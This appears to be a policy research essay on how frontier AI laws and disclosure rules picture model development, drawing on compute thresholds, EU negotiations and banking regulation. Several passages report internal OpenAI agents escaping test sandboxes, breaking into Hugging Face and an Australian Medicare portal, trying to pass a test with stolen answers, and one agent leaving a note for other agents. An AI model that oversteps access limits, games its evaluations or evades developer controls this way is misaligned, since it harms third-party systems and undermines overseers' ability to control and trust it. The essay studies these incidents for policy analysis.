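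Some lawyers and computer scientists conclude that regulators should pay less attention to models and more to their uses. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's effects depend on later training, instructions and the organisation around it, so testing the model alone can't reveal most concrete harms. The paper criticises SB 1047 for requiring such a test before release.

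This argument works well for chatbots that give legal advice or software that screens tenants. It fits the July breach badly, because no customer was using the model and there was no application to regulate. Wang and colleagues allow rules based on a model's technical properties only when rules about uses are impractical, when the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and when the benefits of the rule outweigh its harms. A model that can break out of its test seems to meet the first two conditions. Whether the third is met depends on how much harm the rule would do.

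### Does AI pass down a line from developer to user?

The AI Act gives separate duties to a "provider", who develops a model or system, and a "deployer", who uses a system at work. Part of its definition of a general-purpose model is that others can integrate it "into a variety of downstream systems or applications". The Act assumes that AI passes in one direction, from developer to user. The model's developer gives documents to the company that builds a product with the model, and that company gives instructions to the business that uses the product.

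This arrangement goes back to the original draft of the Act, which assumed that each AI system had a specific purpose. Meyers and colleagues explain that the draft also assumed one firm would develop and market the whole system, including its model. ChatGPT undermined both assumptions. Companies that built products on other firms' models said they couldn't take responsibility for faults in the models, while the models' developers said they couldn't take responsibility for uses they hadn't chosen. Lawmakers responded by adding the model's developer to the top of the chain.

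Wang and colleagues find the same inheritance in American law. Task-specific AI usually has a short supply chain. A bank and its supplier, for example, often build a loan-scoring tool together, and because both know what it is for, they can foresee most of what might go wrong. The maker of a general-purpose model can't foresee most of its uses, and courts have generally been reluctant to hold anyone liable for harm they could not foresee, such as crimes that a telephone company's customers plan over the phone.

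Their examples are bills that mix the two kinds of AI. New Mexico's HB 60 includes content among the things AI can generate, but requires disclosure of the "sources or owners of the datasets" and the "factors in the data" behind an output. A lender can list the factors in a loan score, such as income and missed payments, but nobody can do the same for a paragraph from a model trained on trillions of tokens. New York's A6453-B, an earlier text of the RAISE Act, has the reverse mismatch. It defines AI by its predictions, recommendations or decisions but contains rules against the theft of model weights. This is probably harmless, because other conditions limit the bill to frontier models. The New Mexico mismatch would matter because it is in the disclosure duty itself.

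In practice, AI development has many branches and some loops. Meyers and colleagues describe products that send each question to whichever of several models will answer it best. Developers also use large models to train small ones, a technique called distillation. Under the Commission's guidelines, a small model that the original developer makes this way counts as part of the large model's lifecycle. If another company makes it, that rule doesn't apply, and the small model may fall below the compute threshold even though it probably poses some of the same risks.

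Under the guidelines' indicative test, someone who alters a model becomes its provider if the alteration used more than a third as much compute as the original training. For a model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, another company could use almost 10^25 FLOP on further training and remain below the threshold. Post-training with much less compute can change what a model does, so the test could easily leave responsibility with an original developer that no longer knows how the model behaves.

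Some important companies have no clear place on the line. Google's platform offers more than 130 models and Microsoft's more than 1,700, according to Meyers and colleagues, and Hugging Face offers many more. The Act's "distributor" category covers those who make AI *systems* available, but these platforms mostly host models. They could help to warn everyone who has downloaded a faulty model. Amazon and Microsoft, which both run such platforms, supported the CERRE project, but the authors state that the views are their own, and the suggestion that platforms could do more does not obviously benefit either company.

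In the July breach, Hugging Face was the victim of a model that it neither hosted nor used, so duties to pass information from developer to customer would not have helped it. The public broadcaster KQED reports that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down by itself, days before OpenAI made the connection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that OpenAI had missed, or failed to act on, several warning signs before then.

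Information can also fail to pass between companies within the supply chain. Meyers and colleagues found no duty for the developer of a model with systemic risk and the firms that build on it to tell each other about serious incidents. Below the systemic-risk threshold, a model's developer need not report incidents even if people have died, though the maker of the system built on it may have to. Meyers and colleagues would keep one company responsible before release, to avoid duplicated work, and afterwards require everyone involved to share what others need to fix a problem. This is sensible for customers and suppliers, but informing a company in Hugging Face's position would also require a duty to warn outsiders.

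### Is development a race between two countries?

None of the main duties in the five laws depends on AI development being a race between countries. A company can publish a safety framework or report an incident whether or not it has foreign rivals. Politicians often describe AI as a race between the United States and China, and the frame of geopolitical competition was already present in the congressional tweets that Schiff studied, but this rhetoric does not show that the laws assume a race.

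The clearest candidate in the CSET study is a framework that four US senators, including Mitt Romney and Jack Reed, published in April 2024. They and Senator Maggie Hassan later turned it into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act. Most of the framework's measures do not depend on AI being a contest, although the bill's title presents it as one. The framework would license models according to their potential to help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. It would also set security standards against theft, which would be useful even if all the thieves were domestic criminals.

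The framework comes closer with one measure, which would make companies that sell computing power screen their customers, "paying close attention to foreign persons", in CSET's summary. This would slow a foreign rival only if the rival couldn't train its models without American computing power. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China depend on a similar condition, although they are trade rules and don't regulate how developers build or test models.

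DeepSeek's experience is evidence about that condition. Meyers and colleagues think the company achieved its strong results at low cost partly by using other companies' models and methods. Other developers then adopted techniques that DeepSeek had used. The countries may still be competing, but each builds on some of the other's advances, and a rule that restricts only computing power will not stop this.

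If a rival can copy a new model quickly, an American company gains less from being a few months ahead, so a safety rule that delays it by a month may do the country little harm. But easy copying is also a reason to guard models more closely, as the senators proposed. To choose between these conclusions, an official would need to know how much of a leading model's ability a competitor can copy from its public answers, and how much it can copy only by getting the weights.

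The belief in a race may have its largest effect by preventing rules from being passed. A legislator who thinks any delay helps China may vote against a testing duty or never propose it. CSET's procedure can't detect this effect because it starts from a text, and these decisions leave no wording to analyse. Researchers would have to ask the legislators, or compare their votes on the same duty with and without a warning about foreign competition.

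## Is a simple rule evidence of a mistaken picture?

Critics of frontier AI laws often infer legislators' beliefs from the text of a law. If a law works only when danger begins at release, for example, they conclude that the legislators thought danger begins at release. But the legislators may have known what they were leaving out, accepted the only deal that could win a majority, or copied the wording from another state. There is some evidence for each of these explanations, though its quality varies. A well-informed drafter might also prefer a simple rule where it works better than a complicated one.

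### Drafters who knew what they left out

The people behind the first American compute thresholds were fairly open about the thresholds' faults. They called 10^26 an imperfect starting point, and ABC News reported that both Senator Wiener and Biden's order treated the number as temporary. Anthony Aguirre, whose organisation campaigned for Wiener's bill, considered it a legitimate criticism that thresholds miss part of what their supporters want to capture, but he still thought a rough measure was better than doing nothing.

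However, the story doesn't name the drafters, and it appeared almost a year after Biden signed the order. By then, Sara Hooker and the investors at Andreessen Horowitz had publicly attacked the thresholds, and someone who fully believed in the number in 2023 could have learned to call it imperfect. The admissions are good evidence of what the drafters thought in 2024, but weaker evidence of what they thought when they chose the number.

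A drafter who understands a subject well may still want a crude rule, because it is easy to apply and hard to dispute. One well-known example is the first Basel Accord, the 1988 agreement on how much capital banks must hold. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England officials, describes it as 30 pages long, with only five risk weights, and simple enough for a bank to work out its position with pen and paper. The committee that wrote it recognised its limits and meant it as a backstop to banks' own judgement of risk. Later versions tried to be more precise. By 2010 the documents came to 616 pages, and a large bank needed several million calculations, which gave it far more opportunities to skew a figure in its own favour.

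OpenAI has also proposed a rule that looks naive on paper, though it obviously knows that its own staff use unreleased models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, its plan for a federal law (June 2, 2026), would have the government evaluate the most capable models "before public release" and make companies report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models". Read alone, these provisions might suggest that OpenAI pictured AI as harmless until launch. But elsewhere in the plan, OpenAI concedes that evaluations triggered by deployment may show governments too little, and it asks for periodic outside assessments that would also cover internal deployment. Six weeks after the plan was published, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, mostly using a model the company never meant to release.

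OpenAI knows how it develops its models, so ignorance can't explain why it chose the release trigger. It may have done so because the trigger was practical or because it suited the company. A simple rule can therefore come from an author who understands how models are developed. When nobody has measured what legislators know, it isn't safe to infer from a law's wording that they misunderstand the process.

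### The bargain over foundation models

In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy tried to remove the EU AI Act's binding rules on foundation models, then the usual name for general-purpose models such as GPT-4. Their joint paper proposed that developers publish information about their models and sign codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, according to TIME's *E.U.'s AI Regulation Could Be Softened After Pushback From Biggest Members*. Agence Europe adds that this information would include the results of bias studies and each model's intended uses.

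To justify this, the three governments argued that the inherent risks lie in applications of AI and not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act with mandatory self-regulation*, which relays a Reuters report. This simplified picture of AI leaves out anything a model might do before somebody builds an application with it.

But France had taken nearly the opposite position eighteen months earlier. In May 2022, when it held the presidency of the Council, it proposed regulating these models regardless of how people used them. By late 2023 it had a national champion to protect. Cédric O, Macron's former digital minister, advised the French developer Mistral and owned part of it, and he warned in October that the Act could "kill" the company. Germany had Aleph Alpha, whose founder argued against any regulation of the underlying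 technology on a panel with the economy minister. Chancellor Scholz said the two countries did not want to affect the development of models in Europe. A German spokesperson told TIME that too much regulation too early would hold back innovation, which is an argument about industry that doesn't depend on where the risk lies.

Verfassungsblog (2023) says that the three governments acted under pressure from Aleph Alpha and Mistral. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, thinks their motives were probably domestic but leaves the question open. His caution is sensible, because the evidence consists of the companies' access to the governments, shared interests and timing, and no published record shows a minister changing position because a company asked.

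Lobbying and mistaken beliefs can also go together. Aleph Alpha told TIME that it had advised EU and German bodies on how large language models work, so officials may have got their picture of the technology from a company that wanted lighter rules.

The European Parliament had voted in June to regulate all foundation models. As a compromise, the Commission proposed strict rules for only the most capable models, then weakened those to a non-binding code. Axel Voss, a German member of the Parliament, said Parliament could not accept the three governments' plan. In December, negotiators agreed on binding duties for models with systemic risk and lighter transparency duties for the rest. The agreement kept the codes as a way to help companies comply.

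Agence Europe judged that the Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed. Wang (2025), in an undergraduate thesis at Peking University titled *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, treats the same agreement as a striking retreat and credits it to smaller European companies. The two verdicts differ mainly in which earlier text they use as the starting point. The agreement was much stricter than the three governments' paper and much looser than the Parliament's June text.

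Once negotiators had agreed on two tiers, they needed a threshold to separate them. A politician who wanted strict rules for every model and one who wanted none could both vote for 10^25 FLOP without believing that models become dangerous at that point. The bargain therefore explains why the Act has a threshold, but not why the threshold is based on training compute. A belief that compute makes models dangerous may still have influenced that choice.

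### Borrowed wording

The 10^26 threshold in Biden's order reappears in the California and New York laws, and Illinois modelled its law on those two. If each legislature adopted the threshold from the one before, it is mostly evidence of what federal drafters thought in 2023, and only weak evidence of what lawmakers in New York or Illinois believed.

The states did change other parts. New York shortened the deadline for incident reports, and Illinois added a yearly audit. A legislator can have an opinion on either without knowing how a company trains a model, but judging the threshold, which both states left unchanged, takes more technical knowledge. This suggests copying, though a well-informed legislator might also keep the same definition so that companies don't have to check whether they are covered under three different ones.

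OpenAI openly encourages the states to converge. Its June plan calls the three states' approaches "harmonized" and recommends "reverse federalism", in which states develop common rules and Congress then adopts them for the whole country. The federal law would then override state laws on the same risks. A single national rule would be cheaper for OpenAI to follow than several different ones. The company also argues that common audit standards would let one audit serve several jurisdictions.

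OpenAI presents the three state measures as proof of a "meaningful consensus", although Governor Pritzker did not sign the Illinois bill until five weeks later. How much their agreement proves depends on whether the states chose their thresholds independently. If New York and Illinois took theirs from California, the three laws reflect a single judgement about compute, and any mistake in it appears in all three.

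A clause-by-clause comparison would show how much wording the statutes share, and shared mistakes would be especially good evidence of copying. For example, if the muddled cross-reference in the EU's December 2023 draft appeared in another country's law, it is unlikely that two drafters would have made the same mistake independently.

### When a crude rule works better

Gerd Gigerenzer, a psychologist who defends heuristics, argues that whether a shortcut is good depends on the environment in which people use it. He calls this ecological rationality. For example, picking the fullest restaurant may work well for a traveller in the town centre but badly beside the coach station.

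The statistical side of his argument explains how ignoring information can improve a prediction. Aikman, Galesic and colleagues (2021), in *Taking uncertainty seriously*, which Gigerenzer co-wrote, divide the error of a prediction method into three parts:

prediction error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the amount by which the method is wrong on average. Variance is how much its answers change when it learns from a different sample of cases, and noise is the error that no method can remove. A complicated method usually has low bias because it can fit almost any pattern. But when it has few cases to learn from, it also fits chance features of those cases, so its variance is high. The paper illustrates this with a curve based on London's daily temperatures over a year. A quadratic curve, which has a single bend, was too simple to be correct. Yet when fitted to 30 noisy observations, it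 predicted the whole year better than a far more flexible curve with ten adjustable terms beyond the constant.

Haldane and Madouros applied the idea to bank failures. A bank's capital is the money that absorbs its losses, and regulators compare it with the bank's assets in two ways. The leverage ratio divides capital by total assets. The risk-weighted ratio first multiplies each asset by a weight for how risky regulators think it is.

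Suppose two banks each have $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of assets. One holds only loans to companies, which counted in full under the first Basel Accord, so its risk-weighted ratio is 4 ÷ 100 = 4%. The other holds only mortgages, which counted for half, so its ratio is 4 ÷ 50 = 8% and it looks twice as safe. The leverage ratio, which ignores the type of asset, is 4% for both. Leaving out that information is a mistake if the weights are right, but an advantage if mortgages turn out to be much riskier than anyone assumed.

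Haldane and Madouros studied about 100 banks with more than $100 billion in assets at the end of 2006, of which 37 later failed or needed government intervention. Before the crisis, the risk-weighted capital ratios of the 37 did not differ significantly from those of the other banks. The leverage ratio, a simpler measure, was a better predictor in this sample. It was 1.2 percentage points lower on average among the 37, a difference significant at the 1% level.

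The result was reversed among about 8,500 American banks, mostly small regional ones. The risk-weighted ratio helped to predict the 442 failures (again at the 1% level), while the leverage ratio was not significant even at 10%. *Predicting bank failures*, Yang's later study of 417 failures, also found that leverage was the better predictor for large banks, while both ratios mattered for smaller ones.

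Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations for the reversal. Small banks may be easier to understand, which would make their risk weights more accurate, as Gigerenzer's theory would predict. Alternatively, American banks already had to meet a minimum leverage ratio and may have responded by buying riskier assets, which would show up only in the risk-weighted ratio.

The rule that the leverage ratio beat among large banks was also fairly simple. Aikman and colleagues, who published a fuller version of the same research, note that the banks' 2006 figures still used the first accord's few weights. These data therefore can't show how the leverage ratio would have done against the later rules with their millions of calculations. In the study's sample of 116 banks, a leverage-ratio cut-off of 4.15% caught 74% of the failures and wrongly flagged 35% of the survivors. The researchers chose that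 cut-off using the same banks, so it would probably do worse on new ones.

### Do the conditions hold for AI?

One condition that favours simple rules is a shortage of cases, and frontier AI has few models and even fewer serious accidents. A formula that combined compute, data quality, tools and safeguards into a single danger score would need a weight for each, and regulators would have almost no evidence for estimating those weights.

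The same shortage makes it hard to know whether compute is the right simple measure. Aikman and colleagues compared 11 indicators of bank failure, and one of the simplest, the share of assets that a bank held in cash and government bonds, was among the worst. Haldane and Madouros also used the 37 failures to calculate that a leverage ratio of about 4% would have best balanced missed failures against false alarms, whereas the new international minimum was 3%. Nobody has a comparable list of AI catastrophes to use in choosing between thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP.

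Regulated companies also adapt to rules. Haldane and Madouros cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less informative once people have a reason to manipulate it. Aikman and colleagues found that the leverage ratio predicted failure less well for large American banks, which already had to meet a leverage limit. Aikman and colleagues' simulations of capital rules leave out how banks respond to them. An AI developer could respond to a compute threshold by improving its data or using post-training methods that use less compute, and produce an equally capable model just below the threshold.

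For banks, the damage from this kind of adaptation seems limited. Grill, Lang and Smith, in *The Leverage Ratio, Risk-Taking and Bank Stability*, found that a leverage requirement encourages banks to take slightly more risk, but that the additional capital more than makes up for it. Capital is a protection as well as a measurement, because it pays for losses whatever caused them. By contrast, a company that trims a training run to stay below a compute threshold gains nothing that would absorb the harm if its model helped someone attack a hospital.

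The environment also changes faster in AI than in banking. A bank whose losses exceed its capital is insolvent in any decade, but the compute needed for a dangerous capability falls as algorithms improve. A threshold can therefore fit its environment when officials adopt it and fit badly three years later. The same changes would make a complicated formula less accurate too, so they are not an argument for complexity.

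Haldane and Madouros add that people need experience to choose good shortcuts, and they worried that few bank supervisors had worked through a full crisis cycle of 20 to 30 years. Officials who regulate frontier AI have had only a few years to gain experience. The banking research gives them a reasonable case for using a simple trigger while they learn, but it doesn't show that compute is the right trigger.

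Regulators can also combine simple and complicated rules. Basel III, the agreement that followed the financial crisis, uses both a simple leverage ratio and a more complicated risk-weighted capital ratio, as Buckmann, Gallego Marquez and colleagues (2021) explain on a blog by Bank of England staff. A bank that buys riskier assets to get around the leverage ratio has to hold more capital under the risk-weighted ratio.

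### Telling the explanations apart

Each explanation predicts something that researchers could look for in the records or in how officials behave later.

| Why the rule is simple | What drafting records would contain | What officials would do if the assumption failed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken picture | The assumption as a plain fact, or no mention of it | Show surprise, then want a different rule |
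| Knowing simplification | The omission, and reasons for rejecting alternatives | Show little surprise, and change the rule if a better proxy exists |
| Bargain | Wording that changes when a party's position changes | Wait until a new majority is possible |
| Copying | Text that matches an earlier law, with little discussion | Wait for the original law to change |

More than one row can apply to the same law. A senator may draft a threshold knowing that it simplifies, trade away half of it in committee, and win the votes of colleagues who take the rest at face value.

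Records from before a public controversy are the most useful, because nobody had yet told the drafters what was wrong with the rule. A 2023 staff memo that compared compute with other measures and explained the choice would be much better evidence that the drafters knew they were simplifying than any interview given in 2024.

Policy-makers' stated reasons are easier to find but need checking against the rule itself. Wiener justified the threshold of 10^26 operations by saying it excluded models people had already tested. That reason fitted SB 1047 in 2024 because no public model was above the threshold, but it would not have fitted SB 53 a year later, when at least one was. A legislator who still gave that reason for SB 53 would probably be relying on an outdated picture.

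A review clause, which requires officials to reconsider a rule later, may reflect legislators' doubts about the rule, but legislators also copy such clauses or add them to postpone an argument they can't settle. A clause is better evidence of doubt if it names the doubtful assumption, for instance by requiring officials to check every year whether models below the threshold have matched the dangerous abilities of those above it.

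The most direct test would be to watch what officials do after an assumption fails and ask them whether they accept that it has failed. Inaction alone proves little. The European Commission acknowledged in 2025 that developers could reach the frontier with less compute, but by April 2026 it still had not committed to updating its threshold. Its officials evidently knew about the problem, so the delay must have a cause other than ignorance, such as disagreement among governments or a preference for stable rules.

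Researchers could use the Hugging Face breach to run this test in the American states. OpenAI has asked California to require monitoring during training, and hearings on that change would give legislators a reason to explain what they had expected the original law to catch. If New York and Illinois then adopted the same amendment word for word without holding hearings, the most likely explanation would be that they copied California.

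## Does mandated disclosure give officials a more accurate picture?

Mandated disclosure might give officials a more accurate picture, but nobody has measured what they believed before and after reading a developer's reports, and most disclosure requirements are too new to have produced many reports. In 2026, governments learned about the dangers of unreleased models mainly from victims and from companies that disclosed them voluntarily. The reports most likely to correct a simplified picture of AI development are confidential, and few officials can read them.

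### Five steps from a laboratory to a law

Mandated disclosure improves a rule only if a company notices an event and reports it as required, an official receives and understands the report, and someone then changes the rule. If each of these five steps succeeded in 80% of the cases that reached it, a figure chosen only for illustration, about a third of events would lead to a better rule (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). A single weak step can also limit the whole process. If companies had to report only one event in ten, even a well-staffed agency would not see the other nine.

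A company can overlook an event among billions of test runs, or its lawyers can decide that the event falls outside the legal definition. A report can go unread, or reach someone who doesn't know enough to see why it matters. Even if all these steps work, a well-informed legislator may still lack the majority needed to pass a law.

California designed SB 53 to build this chain. Ziosi (2026) describes the dilemma behind it in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment. A government that acts too early may lock in a bad rule, while one that waits for evidence may act too late. SB 53 is supposed to produce that evidence. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose information about them, and government bodies check the claims.

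### What companies have to disclose

The three state laws impose mostly the same disclosure duties. The table is based on the text of SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), and notes the main differences in the New York and Illinois laws.

| Duty | Recipient | Deadline | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The public, on the company's website | Yearly review; changes published within 30 days | Anyone, apart from redactions |
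| Transparency report on a model | The public, on the company's website | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone, apart from redactions |
| Critical safety incident report | California: Office of Emergency Services. New York: Department of Financial Services. Illinois: emergency agency and attorney general | California: 15 days. New York and Illinois: 72 hours | In California, state officials; exempt from the public records law |
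| Summary of risk assessments of internal use | The same state agencies, though in Illinois only the emergency agency | In California, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the company sets | In California, officials with a specific need to know |
| Independent audit | Illinois only | Yearly from January 2028 | The law includes rules on publishing the results |

Only large frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have to publish a framework and send summaries about internal use. Smaller frontier developers have to report incidents and publish a basic transparency report. In California and Illinois, the deadline for reporting an incident shortens to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

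New York also requires registration. According to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*, a large developer must file a statement of its identity, contact details and ownership before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. Officials can use the statement to identify who makes the models, but it doesn't describe how they are made.

The penalties in the state laws are small for companies of this size. The Future of Privacy Forum gives California's maximum as $1 million per violation, and that is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for it. Illinois's maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. New York's governor announced the same two figures for the RAISE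 Act when she signed it in December 2025.

Under the EU's AI Act, more information stays between the company and the regulator. Most developers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. A voluntary Code of Practice spells out the duties for models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it give the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model's risks, normally by the time they put the model on the market. They also send a first report of a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on the kind of harm. Officials must protect trade secrets in what they receive. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

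### Which reports show how a model is made

California's transparency reports mostly describe a finished product. They must give the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, and its intended uses and restrictions. Large developers add summaries of their risk assessments. The reports don't have to include when staff first used the model or how much post-training it had, so an official could read many of them and still believe that a company trains a model, tests it and then releases it. Many companies voluntarily publish more in long documents called system cards.

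The safety frameworks are more useful for correcting that picture. In each one, the company must explain how it reviews risks before deploying a model or using it "extensively internally", how it protects unreleased weights from theft, and how it handles the risk that a model in internal use gets around its controls. A legislator would learn from those headings alone that a model can be dangerous before release. However, a framework is a plan, and the law sets no standard for it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers only have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, so a vague framework may comply.

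Summaries of internal-use assessments should reveal the most about the months before release, because companies send them during the year whether or not they have released anything. They also have the fewest readers. SB 53 allows the Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general to pass incident and whistleblower reports to the legislature, the governor and the federal government, but the clause doesn't mention these summaries. The office's yearly report to legislators covers only incidents, so a legislator may never learn what the summaries contain.

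*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) calls such limits on sharing confusing, because information about unreleased models is what national security officials are most likely to need. The article also warns that a duty to report the results of risk assessments gives companies a reason to do fewer or weaker ones, unless the law sets a minimum. California's law requires companies to summarise "any assessment" but doesn't say how thorough the assessment must be.

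An earlier version of SB 53 would have revealed more. According to the Assembly's analysis, amendments made in response to the bill's opponents removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and took assessments of internal models out of the public reports. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. The analysis, which described internal use as a separate source of risk, went to a committee hearing in September 2025. Members may not have read it, but they had access to it, which makes ignorance a less likely explanation for the final text.

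### When an accident counts as an incident

Arnold and Llerena write that the three state laws define a critical safety incident in the same way. Three of the four categories require actual harm, from a single bodily injury up to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if the deception happens outside an evaluation designed to produce it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased.

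The Hugging Face breach could satisfy parts of this fourth definition. OpenAI's agents got around restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen answers, which might be deception, though it isn't clear that they hid what they were doing. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* states that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That seems too strong, because the exclusion is for tests designed to elicit deception, and this was a test of hacking skill.

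The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage, so its connection to a future disaster is uncertain. California decided that the breach fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The definition requires a company to determine whether an event shows a greater risk of catastrophe before reporting it. But this usually takes an investigation, and officials don't know there is anything to investigate until they receive a report.

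Officials might learn little even from a reportable incident. California's reporting form must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* lists the same four items for New York. Arnold and Llerena would want to know much more, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the agents had, how long the company took to notice, and whether staff had seen anything similar before. In the Hugging Face case, an answer to that last question could have led officials to the note that an agent left for other agents in May.

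### What officials have received so far

The European Commission has gone furthest in demanding information. It issued its first binding requests on August 29, 2026, less than a month after its enforcement powers began, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set went to companies including developers of some of the most advanced models, and covered safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data or joined informal talks with the AI Office.

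Binding requests can get information that companies might prefer to withhold. Each has a deadline, and a company that sends incorrect, incomplete or misleading information risks a fine. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), relaying a report by the German technology site Heise, connects the requests to the summer's breakouts. It adds that the Commission is building its own test environments so it doesn't have to rely only on the companies' statements. Neither the questions nor the answers are public, so outsiders can't tell whether the Commission asked what models had done before release.

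In May, the Commission still depended on the companies' voluntary cooperation. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that OpenAI had offered it access to a new model, but that four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no such offer. The companies' later briefings to the Commission about their models' break-ins were also voluntary. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*.

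California offers less evidence so far. The requirement for its Office of Emergency Services to produce summaries of incidents begins on January 1, 2027, and the office doesn't seem to have released one early. The first summary will contain only anonymised totals, and it could be nearly empty if few events meet the definition. Legislators should be careful about treating a low number as evidence of safety. After a year in which agents broke into several organisations, a report of no critical incidents would mainly reflect how narrow the definition is.

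New York's registration portal is open, but reporting duties in New York and Illinois haven't begun.

OpenAI's request that California require monitoring during training is the clearest case so far of disclosure leading towards a new rule. The request followed the company's voluntary account of the Hugging Face breach. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* quotes the company as saying developers should look for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise its confidential information. The word "could" would cover near misses, which the current definition mostly leaves out. The proposal also addresses detection, since a company can't report something it hasn't noticed.

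### Eighty-three days before Australia heard

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. The government later tabled in parliament emails and text messages that show how the information passed from one office to the next. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) built a timeline from them.

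The internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of a public model, was assigned to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a health institute. It then broke into the Medicare portal, where it retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of past evaluation and training runs. On September 10, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare.

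The email went to an address for security tips from the public, and nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Staff found it in a daily check of the inbox on Friday afternoon, began to verify it on Monday, and confirmed the flaw on Tuesday. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

| Who did not yet know | Period | Days |
|---|---|---|
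| OpenAI, as far as the records show | June 19 to August 12 | 54 |
| The Australian government | August 12 to September 10 | 29 |
| The Prime Minister's office and the AI Safety Institute | September 10 to 19 | 9 |

Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained mainly about OpenAI's delay in notifying the government. A legal deadline could have shortened that delay. Counting from August 12, when the incident first appears in OpenAI's records, a 15-day limit like California's would have produced a notice by August 27, two weeks earlier than the actual one, and a 72-hour limit would have produced one 26 days earlier. But the longest period was the 54 days before August 12, which neither limit would have shortened because both start when the company discovers an incident. OpenAI may have found the breach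 somewhat before August 12, in which case more of the delay was avoidable.

The American state laws probably wouldn't have required a report. OpenAI said it found no evidence of access to patient records, and nobody has reported an injury or large financial loss. If a report had been required, it would have gone to an American state agency, which would have had to decide whether to tell the Australian government. Australian investigators are also looking at why the government's own systems missed the intrusion, since a victim that detects an attack doesn't need to wait for the developer to report it.

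The email's wording may have slowed things further. It described a "security vulnerability" and explained how a model had made the server carry out instructions. That helped the people who had to repair the server, who handled it much like any other tip about faulty software. The more important news for policy was that an unreleased agent with an ordinary research task had broken into a government system, and the staff who checked the inbox were not the people who most needed to know that.

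Even so, the government eventually responded to the information by setting up a taskforce and ordering a rapid review. According to Information Age, the case also strengthened the government's plans for AI safety legislation in 2027. It is harder to say whether officials now picture AI development more accurately, because a foreign company's break-in would probably have led to a taskforce whatever anyone understood about internal models.

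### Research on disclosure in other fields

Most research on mandated disclosure is about consumers. In *Full Disclosure* (2007), Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil argue that disclosure works when people get the information as part of a decision they are already making. Restaurants in Los Angeles, for example, post hygiene grades in their windows. A customer who sees a poor grade at the door can eat somewhere else, which gives the owner a reason to clean the kitchen.

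Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014) that mandated disclosure usually fails because people don't read the documents, don't understand them, or can't use them to make decisions. A mortgage borrower, for example, may receive dozens of pages that a lawyer would need a day to study, and will usually sign anyway.

A regulator is better placed than a borrower to use disclosures, because reading the reports is part of her job, they come from only a few companies, and she can ask questions about them. A legislator is more like the borrower. He has hundreds of other subjects to deal with and may already feel overwhelmed, like most of the Belgian politicians in the survey that Vis cites. Publishing more documents is therefore unlikely to change his picture of AI unless somebody gives him the important part just before he votes.

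By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must review recent evidence and tell the legislature whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, which determine what and whom the law covers. The summary would reach legislators when they have a decision to make, much as the grade in a restaurant window reaches diners when they are choosing where to eat. But the review covers only those two definitions, so evidence that the definition of an incident is too narrow has no similar route to the legislature.

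Companies' public documents also leave out much of what an official would need to understand development. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, scores developers on how much they reveal. The average score was lower in the 2025 edition than in 2024, and developers revealed particularly little about training data and training compute. The researchers changed their criteria and added companies, so the fall doesn't prove that the same developers became more secretive. The 2025 scores also predate SB 53's duties and don't cover what regulators receive in private.

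### Who reads the reports?

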